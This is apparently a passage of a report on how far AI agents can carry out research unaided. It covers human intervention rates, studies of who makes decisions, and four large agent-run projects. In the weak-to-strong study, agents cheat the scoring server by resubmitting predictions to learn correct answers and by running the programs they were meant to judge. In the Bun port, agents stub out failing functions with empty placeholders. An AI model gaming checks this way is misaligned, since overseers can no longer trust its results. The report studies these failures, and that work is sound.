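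To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused the failures, the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. With the same time and model budgets, nearly all the same failures appeared. This makes it less likely that they came from a fault in one company's model or one scaffold. But the repeat used the same question, so it adds little evidence about how agents would do on other questions.

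Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers were the original authors, so they may have preferred their own approach, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Ordinary peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. A borderline score would therefore have meant little, but scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are hard to explain by bias alone.

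The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that agents do worse than people given the same amount of time. A skilled researcher new to both questions might also fail to write a publishable paper in six days, and the original research took months. But someone who gave an agent one of these questions and returned a week later would have received a lot of competent engineering that didn't produce a usable answer.

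### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in a research project. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better.

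In these 129 moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time.

These numbers come only from moments when the person chose badly, so they don't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, as Anthropic makes clear. A weaker chess player would often improve on a stronger player's worst moves. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

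If one decision in ten were a detour and the other nine were strong, a model that won 64 percent of the detours and 20 percent of the strong decisions would beat the human 24 percent of the time overall. It would win half the time only if detours made up about two thirds of all decisions. This is only an illustration, because real sessions also contain many ordinary moves that are neither detours nor especially strong. A model that fails to beat a strong move also hasn't necessarily made a bad suggestion, since it may have proposed the same move.

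Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the AI judge simply prefers suggestions from other Claude models. The models lost most of those comparisons, so the judge can't have a strong general bias towards them. But the judge has the outcome of each human choice, while nobody tried the models' suggestions. At a detour, it compares a choice that went badly with a suggestion that might also have gone badly in a way it didn't foresee. At a strong moment, it compares a choice that succeeded with an untested suggestion. This hindsight probably raises the models' score on the first set and lowers it on the second.

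The difference between the two models' scores is more informative than either score alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. The newer model had about 17 more wins out of 129. At this sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Some of it could also come from newer models explaining their suggestions more persuasively to the judge.

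Anthropic argues that the test is relevant because daily research is largely a chain of such decisions. A good score on single steps might still not be enough. The two agents in the shadow evaluations made many sensible individual choices and often changed direction on small matters, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Someone has to notice when a series of reasonable steps is leading nowhere, and Anthropic's test didn't measure this because its designers had already found the moment when a better choice was needed.

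### Can AI systems learn research judgment?

Anthropic suggests that "research taste", the ability to choose problems that matter and recognise dead ends, might be just another skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. It compares this to explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles, which models used to do badly. Its most direct evidence is the next-step results, and the improvement METR described in evaluation design also supports the idea.

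The main reason for doubt is the lack of good feedback. Suppose a company trained a model to choose research directions by waiting to see which ones worked. If each project took three months and the company ran 100 at once, it would get 400 scores in a year. A model learning to code can get that many within minutes. The research scores would also be less reliable, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution, and a bad one can pass peer review.

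Anthropic accepts that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgment. It describes a possible future in which progress needs a new idea about how to build models, not just more data and computing power. It thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far.

Companies could avoid the long wait by using an AI judge to score research as soon as a model produces it. Kirgis and colleagues describe a "generator-verifier gap", where AI systems may be better at recognising flawed research than at producing good research. If their AI referee could reliably assess quality, developers could use its verdicts as the reinforcement learning score, and progress might be quick. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. METR also found that models are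 worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, which is another reason for caution.

Training on an unreliable judge could also reinforce the wrong behaviour. The lenient reviewing service would have rewarded a model for early drafts that weren't good enough. A stricter referee might reward it for adding caveats, which is easier than running better experiments.

Records of past work are another source of feedback. Anthropic's next-step judge had an advantage over a referee because it had access to what happened later in the session. AI companies have many such records and could in principle use them to train models to choose better next steps. This would shorten the wait for feedback from months to hours, but only for decisions whose consequences appear within a session, which excludes decisions such as what a team should study for the next year.

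Models might also gain judgment indirectly, from training on code and mathematics. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. If it carries over well, the shortage of direct feedback on research matters much less. METR's ratings of evaluation design and Anthropic's next-step scores both improved, which is evidence that judgment can improve at least somewhat under current methods. But neither result shows how much of the improvement came from training on checkable tasks.

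Measuring how fast judgment is improving is even harder. METR can estimate a doubling time for coding because it has many tasks and a numerical scale. For evaluation design, the public evidence is that AI systems went from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar in about a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but each paper requires an unpublished study and days of work from someone who knows the question well.

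## In real work, how often do people have to step in?

People at AI companies often step in when agents work on long tasks. Over six months in 2026, OpenAI's staff intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed successfully. METR's tests can't measure this, because nobody is allowed to help the agent during a run.

Nearly all the evidence comes from AI companies' records of how people use their products. OpenAI and Anthropic both had AI systems read these records and judge whether the work had succeeded. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, and the results depend heavily on what each company counts as a task, a success or an intervention.

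### How OpenAI counted interventions

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition even if someone corrects it several times during a task.

OpenAI supported the announcement with data from its research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure as well as scientists. It used an AI system to judge, from records of their work with coding agents, whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on more complex tasks.

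These task lengths are rougher than METR's because they are estimates rather than timings of people doing the work. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably raises the success rate, because work with a clear outcome is more often the checkable kind that agents do best.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks of four to eight hours, and the agents complete 70. If people intervened in 36 of those 70, the agents completed 34 unaided. A company could honestly report a success rate of 70 percent or 34 percent, but someone who wants to leave an agent unattended needs the second figure.

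Agents might have completed more than 34 tasks without help, because some interventions are unnecessary. A researcher may see an agent open the wrong file and correct it a minute before the agent would have noticed the mistake itself. If 12 of the 36 assisted tasks would have succeeded anyway, the agents could have completed 46 alone. The log doesn't show which tasks would have succeeded without intervention, but OpenAI could find out by rerunning a sample of them with no human help allowed.

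On the other hand, 34 percent may overstate how useful agents are across the whole job, because people delegate the tasks they expect to work. Suppose the researchers had 200 tasks of this length, did the 100 that looked hardest for an agent themselves, and delegated the rest. If agents completed 34 of the delegated tasks alone and would have completed only ten of the others, their unaided success rate over all 200 would be 22 percent.

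The count of interventions also doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of help. OpenAI's figure covers successful tasks with one or more interventions, so a task counts the same whether the researcher typed "use the newer dataset" or took over halfway and did three hours of work herself.

### OpenAI's November figures

OpenAI's update of 18 November 2026 reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

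| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore failed to complete about two thirds of the longer tasks without help, even in October. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so these numbers don't continue the September series.

The kind of work mattered more than its length. The table combines OpenAI's examples with figures from TechRadar and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some rows are broader than others and may overlap.

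| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, a change in which tasks researchers delegate can raise the overall success rate even if agents don't improve at anything. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and writing code for running finished models, and the success rate for each stays as it is in the table. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36 to 52 percent.

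Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In September the company reported that agents' output had grown notably in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (Infobae, 2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. But OpenAI also says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would hold the success rate down. It is hard to know which effect was larger without the March success rates for each kind of work.

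Agents can be very valuable to researchers even when they often need help. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that correcting an agent usually takes these researchers much less effort than doing the task themselves.

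### How closely can people watch?

The more agents people run at once, the more likely it is that a run had no interventions because nobody was watching it. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. By October, it was using 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The August and October figures aren't directly comparable, because the October one includes weekends.

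At 5.7 agent-workdays, each researcher has almost 46 hours of agent work to follow every day. A researcher who spent eight hours a day, seven days a week, only watching her agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. In mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peaks, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

Researchers therefore deal with many mistakes only afterwards, or miss them. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers described part of the output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. If the classifier marks a run as successful before someone finds such an error, the unaided success rate will be too high.

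Running time also doesn't measure how much useful research agents produce. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much scientific output. Some of the extra hours may go to failed attempts, or to experiments that nobody would have run if they had needed a person's time.

### Who makes the decisions?

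People can intervene rarely and still make most of the important choices. In its September account, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Token counts are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. An agent can recommend cancelling a project in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a tiny share of the output even if agents made every planning decision. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. This is more direct evidence, though it is the company's own description.

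Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions instead. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

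People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude therefore made nearly a third of the planning decisions, a much larger role than one might expect from OpenAI's token figure. But both findings could be right, because choosing an approach within one session is a smaller decision than choosing what a research team should study.

A typical session had about four turns, each a user prompt followed by Claude's work. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100. Claude did more between prompts when it had more control. It took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

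Four turns means three prompts after the first. These may correct the agent, answer its question, or add a new request. People would appear to step in almost constantly if every later prompt counted as an intervention, but far less often if only takeovers counted. The sample also leaves out non-interactive runs, which are a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all use.

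OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the ideas behind new models. Infobae reports that researchers in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as its November report, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

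### Experienced users step in more

People who know a subject well give agents more to do at once. In the Claude Code study, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. "Expert" meant someone who seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as one if she told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and noticed when the script got a case wrong.

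Novices reached "verified success" in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate expertise. A session counted as verified if the classifier judged it successful and it contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

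Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter, which makes it less likely that experts simply chose easier tasks. But the expertise ratings depend partly on how the sessions went, because the classifier used signs such as whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The same person could be rated more expert in a session where she happened to know the answer, and that session would also be more likely to succeed.

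An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that experienced users of Claude Code let more of the agent's actions run without approval but also interrupted it more often. This makes sense if they have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when they see something wrong. A beginner who approves every command may exercise less judgment than an expert who approves none and interrupts twice. The study also found that the longest uninterrupted runs had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45.

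People may step in more often because the agent is weaker, but also because they oversee it better or use it for more ambitious work. If OpenAI's researchers became better at noticing bad experiments early, for example, they would intervene more often and the research would improve.

People also don't always hand over more as models get better. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They called a conversation directive if Claude completed the user's task with little back-and-forth. The share of directive conversations rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. Appel and colleagues suggest that new product features may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. The conversations were mostly chats rather than long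 agent runs, but the same could happen with agents.

### Why Anthropic reports higher success

Anthropic's figures for its own staff look much better than OpenAI's. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Anthropic also says that its staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year.

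This 76 percent isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35 percent, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's agents need half as much help. OpenAI grouped tasks by length, while Anthropic grouped them by difficulty. A task's length doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty, since a routine problem can take all day and an open-ended one only twenty minutes. The companies also used different judges, and Anthropic's was another Claude model that read the session.

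A judge that reads only the session misses what happens afterward. An engineer who is short of time might close the session without complaint and fix the code by hand, and the record would show no correction. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* acknowledges this limit in its own data, which can't show whether anyone later used the code or discarded it.

The success rate in that study also depends heavily on how success is defined. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 91 or 92 percent of sessions were at least partially successful, but only 28 to 33 percent were verified successes. The gap includes some good work that left no hard evidence, as well as work that somebody still had to finish.

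### Do benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work?

Success falls as tasks get longer, both in METR's tests and in real use. Appel and colleagues found this pattern in Claude usage from November 2025. The dispute is about how long tasks can get before agents become unreliable.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that popular forecasts badly exaggerate agents' abilities because they rely on benchmarks. He calculated his 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI after raising the company's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His nine-minute figure for Google comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model.

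Naam compares these numbers with the horizons expected from METR's tests. Many forecasters estimate those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model capability, because about five more points on the index have gone with a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. This method gives an expected horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one in its data, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam says the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

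Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either kind of forecast implied. Google's published data cover only one period, so they can't support or contradict this claim.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below uses the same S-shaped curve as METR and assumes every task in a group has the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

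| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which agents succeed alone half the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length at which they succeed alone 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80 percent matches Naam's, partly by luck, because he first adjusted the success rates upwards. At 50 percent, the horizon is a little over two hours, about 18 times shorter than the working week reported for METR's tests. Naam's point about the level therefore doesn't depend on choosing the stricter standard.

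The growth rate does depend on the success rate used. The horizon at 50 percent grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months. At 80 percent it hardly grew. But the 80 percent numbers are much less reliable, because they require extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. If agents had completed 14 percent of the longer tasks in March instead of 13, the March horizon would have been nine minutes, and it would have nearly doubled by October.

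The forecasting method predicts faster growth than either row shows. The iXBT article reports that the Epoch index is rising by 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate and 16.4 by OpenAI's internal version. At five points per doubling, horizons should have become three or four times as long between March and October. OpenAI's data therefore supports Naam's claim that real work lags behind the forecasts, but the claim that the lag is growing very quickly depends on the least reliable part of the curve.

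Naam accepts that even a large gap closes quickly under exponential growth. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's tests. If horizons in real work grow more slowly, agents will take longer to reach today's benchmark level, and benchmark horizons will be even further ahead by then.

### What could cause the gap?

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. The testers in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* were new to each task, and an insider might be up to ten times faster. Naam notes that the AI 2027 forecasters also expected real-world task lengths to differ from METR's. If OpenAI's task lengths are closer to an insider's time, a ten-hour task in METR's tests might count as one hour at OpenAI. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold and his 41-fold gap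 to about fourfold.

Agents may also fail because they lack knowledge that insiders have. For example, a researcher may remember that half the results in a folder came from a broken run. If nobody wrote this down, the agent will probably include those results in its analysis. METR avoids this problem by making its tasks self-contained. Giving the agent more information about the project might help, even with the same model.

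Unclear goals have a similar effect. METR specifies exactly what counts as success in its instructions, while a busy researcher might type "see why the new run looks worse" and decide what she meant after reading the answer. If she then asks for a different comparison, her request may be logged as an intervention, even though the agent did what she literally asked. Naam tried to correct for ambiguous requests, but it is hard to separate a bad request from one that a good colleague would have understood or asked about. Experts have more success with Claude Code, which suggests that how people direct an agent matters.

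Standards are often stricter at work too. METR counts a program as successful if it passes the tests, but colleagues also need to understand a change and build on it. An agent might finish an experiment correctly but store the results where no other tool can find them. This would pass a test that checks only the result, but at work someone would have to step in.

Finally, benchmarks and workplaces contain different tasks. METR's tasks are checkable, which favours agents. At work, researchers can avoid giving agents tasks that look hopeless, which raises the success rate, but they also delegate harder tasks as they trust agents more. Delegating harder tasks could make real-work horizons appear to grow slowly even while agents improve quickly. A team that always delegated the hardest tasks agents could manage might see the same success rate every month, even as those tasks became much harder.

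## What did people still decide in the largest projects that agents carried out?

In four large projects that Anthropic's staff and research fellows published in 2026, agents worked for days or weeks and did nearly all of the technical work. People still chose the goal, supplied the tests that defined success and decided whether to accept the result. They also changed tests and instructions while agents were working, changes that a count of interventions could easily miss.

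In all four projects, a program could check the agents' progress. Two were software projects, and two were research in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. The figures below come from the people who ran the projects.

| Project | Agents at once | Running time | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Bun to Rust | About 64 at peak | 11 days | About $165,000 | The new version passed Bun's whole test suite |
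| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | The compiler can build Linux |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 9 | 5 days | About $18,000 | Agents recovered 97% of a performance gap |
| Ten alignment failures | 5 per failure | Up to 48 hours per failure | About $4 per agent-hour, before computing costs | Agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score |

### Porting Bun to another language

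In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, describes how agents rewrote all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code in Rust. Developers use Bun to run, test and package JavaScript programs. Most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

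Sumner decided at the start that the agents would port everything at once and keep the new code as close as possible to the old code, leaving improvements for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Bun's Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

The agents worked in about 50 workflows. Typically, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Within about two minutes of starting the first full run, agents sharing a copy of the code began undoing each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. Both times he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. He spent most of the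 11 days reading output and looking for problems like these.

Bun's existing test suite mostly defined success. It recorded what Bun's developers wanted the program to do in tens of thousands of situations, and a full run on Linux makes almost 1.4 million individual checks. The developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and the Rust version. Agents worked through the failing tests until none were left. In the two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

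Sumner still had to decide whether to accept more than a million added lines of code. He confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and read a lot of the new code next to the old. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Then he merged the code but didn't yet trust it enough to release it.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced and the test suite had missed, all of them since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In another case, an agent had used 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, and had left a comment that a later stage would replace it. The lower value cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit that limit.

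The port seems to have held up well so far. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June, and the software developer Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Prisma, whose hosting service runs on Bun, compared the two versions on a known memory leak. The old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new one stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096.

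Bun (2026) released the Rust version to everyone on 20 August. Sumner's count of 19 faults predates that release, so it excludes any faults users have found since. According to Bun, the new release starts 50 percent faster on Linux and uses up to 35 percent less memory. But the announcement covers all the work since version 1.3, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the port.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. Nobody can test that estimate, but even if it is several times too high, the port was still much faster with agents. The project fits AL4 better than AL5 because Sumner supervised it throughout. Willison called the process "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and someone with less experience of Bun might not have got the same result from the same agents.

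### A compiler built from scratch

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions that a computer can run. He wanted it to be able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. He specified a few parts of the design and left the rest to the agents.

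Carlini let each agent choose its own task, and it usually picked the next most obvious problem. The agent wrote a small file to tell the others that the task was taken. When it finished, a new session began, and the agent picked another task.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He collected existing compiler tests, wrote scripts that used the new compiler to build well-known programs, and added tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change. He also kept the test output short, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. He gave the agents a quick option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of the tests, because they would otherwise spend hours running them.

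This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, but the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that already builds Linux correctly. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve the files from the agents' compiler. An agent could switch half of those files back to GCC, see whether the fault disappeared, and keep halving the group that could contain it. With 100 files, this would find a single faulty file in about seven rounds. Different agents got different random files, so they could work on different bugs.

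Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", but he noticed that 16 agents were wasting their time, worked out why and redesigned the task. Without that decision, the agents might have stayed stuck. A log of their sessions might still fit his description, because he changed the tests and not the agents' work.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It also has serious defects. Even at its best settings, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimization turned off. Its output for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs is over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the defects but didn't fully succeed, because new features and fixes frequently broke something else.

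In Carlini's earlier attempt at the same project with Opus 4.5, passing tests was a poor guide to usefulness: the compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Lattner (2026), who has built several widely used compilers and languages, reviewed the Opus 4.6 version in *The Claude C Compiler*. Willison lists as one of Lattner's main points that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the software more important.

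### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, many of which are wrong. They want the strong model to learn the task without copying the mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

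recovered share = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and c is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If w were 60 percent and c were 80 percent, recovering 23 percent of the gap would make s about 65 percent, and recovering 97 percent would make it about 79 percent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days. The comparison favored the agents, which worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would have worked 112. The agents could also invent their own methods and started with the researchers' versions of the existing ones. But their work cost only about $22 an hour, so the result is impressive even if a larger human team could have matched it.

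Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that people deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success. They also picked the models and data, removed patterns that agents might exploit, and wrote the scoring rules. The researchers gave each agent a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 70 percent. Giving the agents a detailed workflow made them do worse.

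The agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. The scoring server accepted unlimited attempts, so an agent could submit its predictions twice, changing one answer, and learn the correct answer from whichever attempt scored higher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues tried to block such tricks, but the agents found new ones. People had to detect the cheating and disqualify the results.

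People then tested whether the honest methods also worked on mathematics and coding. The best recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released to customers, produced a gain of half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues report that the trial used a method that had recovered 78 percent, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore leaves open whether the 97 percent method would work on a large model. The researchers suspect they set up the trial badly, and they also think the agents tend to come up with ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

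### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to prevent some of these problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents look for ways to train small models out of ten bad behaviours, including deception and flattering agreement with users. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. The agents submitted trained models instead of individual answers, so they could not extract the answers as agents had in the earlier study. The researchers also hid one of the benchmarks for each behaviour from the agents and used it to check whether the improvement carried over.

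The scoring rule contained several human judgments. Agents had to raise the geometric mean of their results on three to five benchmarks, because the researchers had decided that success on one test should not make up for failure on another. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, its ordinary average is 63 percent, but its geometric mean is 43 percent. If a method shows no improvement on just one benchmark, it scores zero.

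For all ten behaviours, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents hadn't seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the average human idea closed 20 percent. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20 percent, which suggests that this idea closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

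The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by three points, the top score would be about eight points too high by luck alone. The unseen benchmark is better evidence that the agents' methods worked, but the researchers had no chance to improve theirs in the same way. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

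The researchers also tested whether agents benefit from human direction. Thirty runs began with a researcher's idea and thirty with an idea the agents chose, and both groups did about equally well. This differs from the weak-to-strong study, where separate starting points helped a lot. The newer model may need less direction, or these behaviours may already have well-known remedies. For flattery, 98 percent of the methods used one published technique. Both groups also read the same survey of earlier research, so they all had human ideas to draw on.

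The known defects came partly from a check that was too loose. To protect the models' other abilities, the evaluator rejected a method if performance clearly fell on any of three general tests. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the evaluator could miss a drop of about 11 points. All ten chosen methods made models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop on its own could have been chance, but if the methods did no harm, ten drops out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand tries. That figure assumes the results were independent, which was not fully true because some methods used the same model.

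In a trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65 percent of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been trying to raise the model's score on the same automated audit used to measure these results, so the two versions may differ more on other measures.

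In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an alternative version of the study on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper instead refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". That wording is more accurate, because people chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. For each candidate benchmark, they inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting it.

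### From steering the work to building the check

In all four projects, people decided less about individual steps and more about what the work should be and how to check it. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

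But people couldn't finish the check in advance. Carlini added tests in response to the agents' mistakes, Sumner rewrote instructions after false starts, and Wen and colleagues discovered loopholes only when agents used them. People were still steering the agents, but they did it by changing the process, which can affect many agents at once. A company that counted only direct corrections to agents would record very little of this steering.

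The checks also determined which defects survived. Bun's tests didn't cover the 19 faults, and the test of general abilities was too small to catch a moderate loss. Agents can work towards a standard for days, but a person usually has to notice what the standard leaves out.

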